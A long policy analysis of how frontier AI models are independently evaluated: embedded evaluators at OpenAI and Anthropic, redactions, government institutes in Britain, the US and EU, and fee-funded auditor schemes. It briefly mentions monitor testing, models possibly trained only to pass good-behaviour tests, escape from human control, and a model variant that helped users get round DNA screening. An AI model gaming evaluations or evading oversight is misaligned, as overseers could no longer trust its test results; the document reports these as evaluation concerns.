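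On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail. The table compares the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

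| Evaluator and company | People or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff encouraged to talk freely | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
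| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected internal evaluations | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

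OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This removes part of the benefit of being on site, although Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

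The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction, because dangers in those models are a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over OpenAI will see them, but the public won't. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but calls them a retreat from what Altman promised. Both points seem right. The agreements also do well on one of the Forum's conditions, since OpenAI is embedding several organisations with different skills.

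### Whether embedding saves evaluators' resources

METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

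Access saved METR the work of building new tests and running thousands of attempts, because Anthropic had already collected most of the data. The results also apply to more than one model, and Anthropic released at least two flagship models during those eleven weeks. A permanent team could save more work, since it wouldn't have to negotiate terms for every release or learn the company's systems from scratch.

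But this work takes a lot of labour. Apollo's team of six will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, nearly four times as much as METR's study took. METR has almost a quarter of its technical staff, six people, at Anthropic, so it could hardly place similar teams at many other companies.

Because of secrecy, what a METR team learns at Anthropic can do little to help colleagues studying another company. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and that they discuss it by codename. A company can also easily recruit staff embedded there. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

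Embedding therefore probably teaches evaluators more per hour of work, but about fewer companies. METR has already given Anthropic a large share of its attention. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published at least six reviews or assessments of Anthropic's risk reports, monitoring systems and research, not counting its short summaries of new models. Under a voluntary system, evaluators work with the companies that invite them, and the companies that most need watching may be the least likely to do so.

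### Access without enough evidence

One objection to this approach, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that an evaluator can see a company's documents and still find that they prove very little. METR had this problem when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It shared non-public material with METR, but METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but said the report itself didn't establish that conclusion.

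Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. More access would not have fixed a poor survey. METR had the expertise to find its faults, but someone at Anthropic still had to collect better data.

Deeper access did change METR's conclusions later in the year. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low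 but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not have discovered the difference between the two versions through an API, however many tests it ran.

### What redactions hide

METR published its larger study of Anthropic on the same day, 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that share.

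The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could conclude that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

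METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

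Parts of this study fit Chan's argument closely. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on the subject and had no way to make Anthropic continue the check. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

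For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The terms it announced in October limit redactions to categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. It isn't clear how much more METR could have published under the new terms, because a detailed account of algorithmic progress might well reveal something about architecture.

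Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, tried to get the missing evidence by asking Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December, saying the material was too commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would seem to address Anthropic's stated worry about competitors, unless the company expects the committee to leak the report.

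In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity in September, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why the published evidence matters so much. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of their safety claims are also too vague to prove or disprove.

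Cotra would rather see outside evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside researchers could help set standards, and the public could tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this ideal, although METR withheld its prompts and code, but that METR's November study of Anthropic fell well short because the company removed so much.

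The case for access still holds, since Cotra's investigations would also need it. But the comparison with bank supervisors is weaker, because supervisors have settled rules to apply and the legal power to enforce them.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Access is more useful if companies fix the problems evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to check whether companies do this. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, describing problems that could pose a real hazard by the standards of developers' own safety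 policies.

The team then looked for public responses to the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of these findings, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

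The 86% is almost certainly higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A company can fix a problem without announcing it, and crediting an outside tester means admitting that its own staff missed something. Problems may be especially easy to fix quietly when they are reported in time to change a model before release. Casper is also a co-author of the paper on access levels, so the two works are not independent arguments for stronger outside testing.

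If a company doesn't say whether it fixed a problem, evaluators have to test the next model for it again, which takes more of the same few specialists' time and uses more of the same rate-limited access. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. Evaluators embedded in a company could do some of the follow-up sooner, because they can see whether engineers made a change, but they could publish only what their agreements allow.

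## The view that governments should hold the testing capacity

Some people want governments to do much more of the testing themselves, with their own specialists, compute and secret information, partly because governments could make a company respond to what they find and nonprofits can't. Britain has gone furthest with AISI. In the United States, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, about ten times what it gets, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

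One economic argument is that everyone benefits when someone catches a dangerous model before release, including people who never use it. No single customer or donor has a good reason to pay for as much testing as society needs, so the state has to make up the difference, as it does with disease surveillance. Public money can also be steadier than donations. AISI's parent department, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has set aside £240 million of "continued investment" in AISI over the four financial years to March 2030 (DSIT, 2026). METR, by contrast, has said that fundraising partly limited its hiring.

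Classified information matters most in tests for weapons risks, because evaluators need it to judge some of a model's answers. Even a good list of test questions could be classified, because it would show which problems are hard. An evaluator without security clearances has to build its tests from published material, so it can't measure the help that would matter most to a weapons programme. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, using expertise that a private laboratory could not have supplied.

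Governments also see attacks that outsiders don't. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). State investigators can study the records of such an attack and turn them into a realistic test. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI works with the national security community and other government experts, so it is well placed to use such records.

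A state institute also has better access to people in power. In an advertisement for its *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and this seems accurate. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham, and No. 10 published the letter the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham now wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. METR has published similar warnings but has no comparable way of getting a prime minister to act on them.

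The last argument for government testing is that governments have no commercial stake in the results. This is true of AISI's testers, whose budget comes from public funds, but less true of DSIT, the department above them. DSIT lists growth and prosperity first among its four outcomes. It has a fund of up to £500 million to back British AI, and a partnership with Google Cloud to modernise government IT and train civil servants. In October, the British government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. AISI's staff gain nothing personally from these deals, but a minister who has just announced one might prefer not to publish a harsh report about the same company.

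### Britain's institute

AISI's £240 million over four years is £60 million a year, or about $80 million. On 24 October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement didn't give a period. If spread over the same four years, the extra money would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with the 25 listed on METR's website. Between November 2023, when it began work, and July 2026, it tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released flagship models at roughly that rate between June and November 2026. To cover Google, xAI, Meta and the main Chinese developers as well, AISI would have to test much faster. The total is also a poor measure of how thoroughly AISI examined each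 model, because it doesn't separate quick automated runs from several weeks of expert probing.

Salaries probably take up less than half of the AI Security Institute's budget. In one advertisement, it offered research engineers between £85,000 and £135,000, and it also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, according to its recruitment page. A hundred people at the top of that range would cost about £17 million a year, including pension contributions but not payroll taxes. Some senior staff will earn more, and there are non-technical staff to pay, but tens of millions of pounds should remain for compute, grants and contractors.

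The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its computing resources as "substantial" and says it has priority access to top models. Britain's public supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they can't run Claude or GPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI hands over the weights. To test most frontier models, then, a government needs tokens on the developer's servers, much as METR does. The number of tokens matters because AISI has warned that lower-budget tests can understate cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

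A government institute can act most freely with open-weight models, because it doesn't need an invitation from the developer to test them. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two recent ones from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap, which developers have little reason to pay an outsider to measure, because it suggests how soon an ability that appears in a closed and guarded model will be available to anyone with enough hardware.

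### The American centre

CAISI works on a much smaller scale. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million and still followed the instruction.

FedScoop reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Its budget therefore stayed flat while companies released more models and the models became harder to test. At the lowest salary in METR's March 2026 job advertisement, $10 million would pay for 35 people, the same number as METR has, and leave nothing for compute or offices. Federal salaries are lower, and CAISI can get some help from the rest of NIST, but it still couldn't afford a technical staff anywhere near the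 size of AISI's.

The centre's current headcount is unclear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, calls the centre "tiny" and says that people have left. Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting head since then. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

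In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software trade association, wrote to House appropriators asking for more funding for both NIST and CAISI in fiscal 2027 (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. These requests have had no visible effect so far. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and in November ABC News still put the allocation at $10 million a year.

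### Europe and the smaller institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through an API, and to its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

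Using these powers takes technical staff, and the AI Office has probably never had enough. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators, and AI safety was only one of five units. The office therefore buys in expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, which is roughly one year of CAISI's funding, spread across several contractors. Five of the six lots covered types of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader social risks. The sixth was for software to test agents.

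| Institute | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £60 million a year to March 2030, plus £120 million over an unstated period | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million a year | Small, with no permanent head since July 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside technical help, besides its own running costs | More than 140 planned for the whole office | Legal power to demand access |

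According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Most are small or borrow their staff from an existing organisation. Japan put its institute inside a government IT agency, Singapore used a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea chose a state electronics laboratory. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years, part of it for research grants. India's institute, announced in 2025, works through a network of universities and other partners. Budgets of this size can pay for good research and tests in local languages, but not for a full examination of every frontier release, and it would be wasteful for ten countries to try.

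### How a small institute extends its reach

An institute can get more testing out of its budget by sharing the work, starting with the developers. AISI has access agreements with the major ones. An agreement settles the legal terms once, so staff don't have to renegotiate them before every release, and the developer normally supplies the model and the tokens. AISI has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that goes beyond testing finished models. In return, the developers get free advice. Narayan said in another answer published by Parallel Parliament that AISI's tests have found a large number of vulnerabilities in their models.

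The institute uses contractors for skills it doesn't want to keep on its permanent staff. DSIT's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* sought an outside partner to work on hacking and on models that act by themselves. Contracting is quicker than hiring civil servants, but the contractor has to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The government also can't share what it knows about weapons unless the contractor's staff have clearances, so the work for which a state institute is most valuable is the hardest to contract out.

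Grants reach universities and nonprofits that wouldn't bid for a government contract. In 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with awards of up to £200,000 each, for research on safeguards and related problems. AISI has also funded METR. A £200,000 grant costs little more than employing one senior engineer for a year, pension included, and it may support work by a professor who would never join the civil service. But the government has less control over grantees, who choose their own pace and will rarely set aside other work to examine a model that comes out in nine days.

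Shared software costs even less. Several other national institutes now use AISI's Inspect, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for governments, companies and nonprofits, which would make it cheaper for new evaluators to start. Shared software also makes joint testing much easier.

Joint tests have taken two forms. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute could check the other's results, and the developer had only one combined exercise to handle. In the other form, a larger group of countries tests models already on the market. In 2025, for example, an international network of institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Singapore led the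 work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. Participants ran many of the tasks in their own languages, which matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or French.

The second form suits small institutes best. Each contributes a few native speakers and some staff time, and gets results it could not have produced alone. But coordination between so many governments is slow, usually too slow for the testing window before a model's release. For urgent work on a new model, a small country will probably have to rely on whatever the British or Americans choose to share.

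### When governments change their minds

Both leading institutes have changed direction since 2023. In 2025 they dropped "safety" from their names, and CAISI has since been renamed again and gone through two directors in four months. The same could happen to AISI. A four-year settlement gives it some protection, but a later government could reopen the settlement or give the institute a different job.

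Supporters can reply that donors and investors also change their minds, usually with less warning. Congress could also protect CAISI by writing it into statute. A future president would then need another act of Congress to abolish it, but could still leave it without a director. The objection has some force, though, because an evaluation team is easy to break up and slow to rebuild. METR might survive the loss of one donor if it could find another, but CAISI has no obvious replacement for funding from Congress.

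Politics can also interrupt access. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The companies had no legal duty to share models with Britain. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer count on keeping it.

The delay probably did little harm, since none of the flagship releases counted earlier came in the two weeks after the news broke. A permanent rule of this kind would be much worse. SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 19 days, so a wait of 17 days could use up nearly all the time available before a release. The rule would also make Britain, with more than 100 technical staff, wait for reviews by American agencies whose specialist centre has an eighth of AISI's money. The British government could make access a condition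 of selling models in Britain, but that would require legislation and might provoke the American government further.

### Pay and turnover

Governments struggle to match what specialists can earn elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, told the House science committee in July that it was difficult to recruit people to government, and even harder to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in industry.

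AISI's advertised pay shows how large the gap is. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, its top salary for research engineers is about $181,000, or about $234,000 with the pension contribution. METR's lowest advertised salary in March was above $285,000, before any benefits. Living costs and ordinary salaries are higher around San Francisco than in London, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. But AISI also competes with companies that can offer equity, including Google DeepMind in London.

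Even so, AISI has hired senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. These recruits are probably drawn by influence and by access to models and information that no university could offer. This is good evidence that a government can overcome the pay gap, but it comes from only one institute, which has strong political support. CAISI has a flat budget and no permanent head, so it has much less to offer the same candidates.

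Kratsios's answer is "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. This might work quite well for engineers, whose knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly anyway, but it would require constant recruitment. If technical staff stayed for two years on average, an institute with 100 of them would have to replace 50 a year, and each newcomer would spend some months learning the job or waiting for a clearance. People who expect to return to industry also have a reason not to upset future employers. Rules that keep them off assessments of those companies would help, but would be hard to apply when so few companies build frontier models.

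### Whether a state evaluator is independent

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

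AISI advertises its closeness to the head of government, and this seems to have made it more effective. More importantly, AISI publishes a good deal of its work, while CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began to ask why in August. CAISI's reports may now go to people who can use them, but outsiders can't check whether they are accurate or whether anyone acted on them. Weapons information can justify keeping a report private, but it is much harder to justify keeping all of them private.

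The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It is also part of the executive branch, so being in a government department doesn't prevent an agency from publishing unwelcome results if it has an established duty to do so. It helps that crash tests are well understood, whereas experts still argue about what an AI evaluation proves.

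AISI has had problems with accountability too, although they look minor by comparison. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a response. AISI then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. Parliament can at least complain publicly and expect a reply, but it has no similar authority over METR or SecureBio.

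Testing by a government also doesn't mean the government will act. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief that AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

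This example is not quite fair to AISI, which concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, severe disruption to society and loss of control. But even a perfect test of Grok's image generator would have left xAI free to release it, because a state institute gives a government evidence and ministers still have to decide to act on it. The Belfer Center study found only one case in which policymakers took binding action on an adverse finding.

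### The bills in Congress and the White House framework

The main American proposal is Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363. It would establish CAISI in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and it could provide less.

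Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. With $100 million, CAISI would have more than AISI's basic budget of £60 million a year, though less than AISI might get with its new money. With $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of AISI's basic budget.

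The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too. If the limit stays, it may matter as much as the money, because a centre with $100 million and a low cap on specialists could buy compute and hire contractors but would have few people able to judge the contractors' work.

On the same day, the committee approved two other bills that bear on testing. One would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving academics and students shared computing power and data, which would help university evaluators, who have the least compute. The other would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which could help show whether companies fix what testers find. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a broader draft that would combine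 a permanent CAISI with safety rules for frontier models and limits on many state AI laws. Those limits will probably make the draft harder to pass than H.R. 9363 alone. Other proposals would require private audits instead of government tests.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a general consensus had formed by September that Washington would not act soon. For now, the federal government relies on the White House's voluntary framework, under which companies largely police themselves. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the framework requires, and that they should agree among themselves on what they want. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept to the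 pact.

The official is right that companies know their own models best. But according to Curi, some White House officials consider the existing private evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, which ought to be a reason to strengthen CAISI. If an administration trusts neither METR nor a large public agency to check the companies, it has to trust the companies to check themselves. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomes what the companies are doing but thinks their goodwill is not enough.

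With $100 million, CAISI could examine far more models in greater depth and keep specialists ready for the next release. But companies could still refuse to let it examine their models unless Congress also gave it a right of access like the one the EU AI Office has.

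## The view that developers' fees should pay for accredited auditors

Congress could also leave most of the checking to private auditors and have AI developers pay for it. Public companies already pay outside accountants to examine their books, and in the United States a board under government oversight supervises those accountants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a September memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes applying this idea to AI through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to them. An audit here checks a developer's models and practices against a standard and may include evaluations.

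Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a large government testing agency because they expect such agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. CAISI's recent history partly supports their worry. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a White House that wanted to influence audits could pressure the officials who assign them.

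### From the fee to the audit

Under the proposal, money and work would take separate routes:

1. An auditing organisation applies to the clearinghouse, which accredits it if it meets minimum standards.
2. A developer that opts in pays its fee to the clearinghouse and not to an auditor.
3. The clearinghouse uses the fees to finance accredited auditors, including new ones.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse chooses the auditor and tries to avoid conflicts of interest.
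5. The auditor does the work and reports what it found.

The second and fourth steps distinguish this from an ordinary market, where the developer chooses the auditor and pays it directly. An auditor that reports something embarrassing may lose the client, and there is evidence from other industries that this risk affects what auditors write. SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant helped people get round DNA screening, the kind of result that could lead a developer to choose a different evaluator next time. With a clearinghouse, OpenAI would have paid the same fee whatever SecureBio found, and would have had no say in who tested the next model.

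The developer would also have to open its systems to auditors it had not chosen. Accreditation would therefore have to cover security as well as skill, or companies would have good reason to object to their assigned auditor.

Thurnherr and colleagues made a similar proposal in January 2025, recommending accreditation and a broker between evaluators and AI companies. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests putting a pooled fund under an independent nonprofit, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. Under this proposal, assessors would need a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. A nonprofit would be easier to set up than a federal body because it needs no act of Congress, but it would have less authority over a developer that disliked its assigned auditor.

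### What drug companies pay

Drug regulation shows how much money fees can raise. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) towards the cost of reviewing their products. In fiscal 2026, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies also paid an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved product covered by the fee programme. Industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

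OpenAI and Anthropic released at least eight flagship models in 2026. If they had paid the FDA's fee per application for each one, the fees would have raised about $37 million, nearly four times CAISI's yearly budget. That would pay 74 people the top salary METR advertised in March, before the cost of benefits, compute or offices. The developers could easily afford it, since one fee is about 0.05% of the spending of a company that puts $10 billion into AI.

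The FDA's fees have been steady as well as large. Congress has renewed them every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027. The FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding of the agency above a set level, so legislators can't simply replace taxpayers' money with the industry's. In its first five years with the fees, the FDA hired about 600 more people for drug reviews, and the reviews became much faster.

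However, the FDA was hiring doctors, chemists and statisticians, whom universities had been training for generations. It also had time. The agency aims to finish most standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, while OpenAI and Anthropic together release a flagship model about once a month. A fee could pay for people to be ready before a model arrives, but nobody could review each model at the FDA's pace.

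A drug company also can't refuse to pay, because it can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. The clearinghouse fee would be voluntary, so a developer could join, get an auditor it disliked and leave. If six developers shared the cost equally and one left, the other five would each have to pay 20% more to keep the same number of auditors. Companies with more to hide would also have less reason to join.

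Supporters can point to several reasons why a developer might join anyway. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, notes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A clearinghouse audit would be a convenient way to keep that promise, and insurers might eventually demand one too. These incentives would probably be enough for companies that already work with METR or SecureBio, but reaching the others would require a compulsory fee or a law mandating the audit.

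### Audits in law

Several laws and bills now do something like this, though none of them sets up a clearinghouse.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill in a House committee | Yearly audits; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier's report at least every six months |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law | Yearly independent audits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Laws | Standards for verifiers and a state registry of auditors |
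| HB 797 (Virginia) | Law | A study of how to license auditors |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for developers | Outside evaluation, with free access to the model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors or evaluators |

The most demanding of these is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill would require two kinds of outside check.

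The first would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each year they would have to hire a third party to check whether they follow their own safety framework, the document that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

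Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, a much harder question than whether the company followed them. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. The department could order extra assessments, for example after a serious incident.

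Both kinds of auditor would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need, and a developer that refused access could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Auditors would therefore depend much less on developers' goodwill, a dependence that limits METR's work today. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as in an ordinary market.

State laws are more modest so far. Of the three states in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only Illinois requires audits of frontier developers. California's AB 1405 allows only those on a state registry to offer or conduct AI audits, and SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards. California plans to certify verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing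 us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and on what counts as an adequate audit. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill early in 2027.

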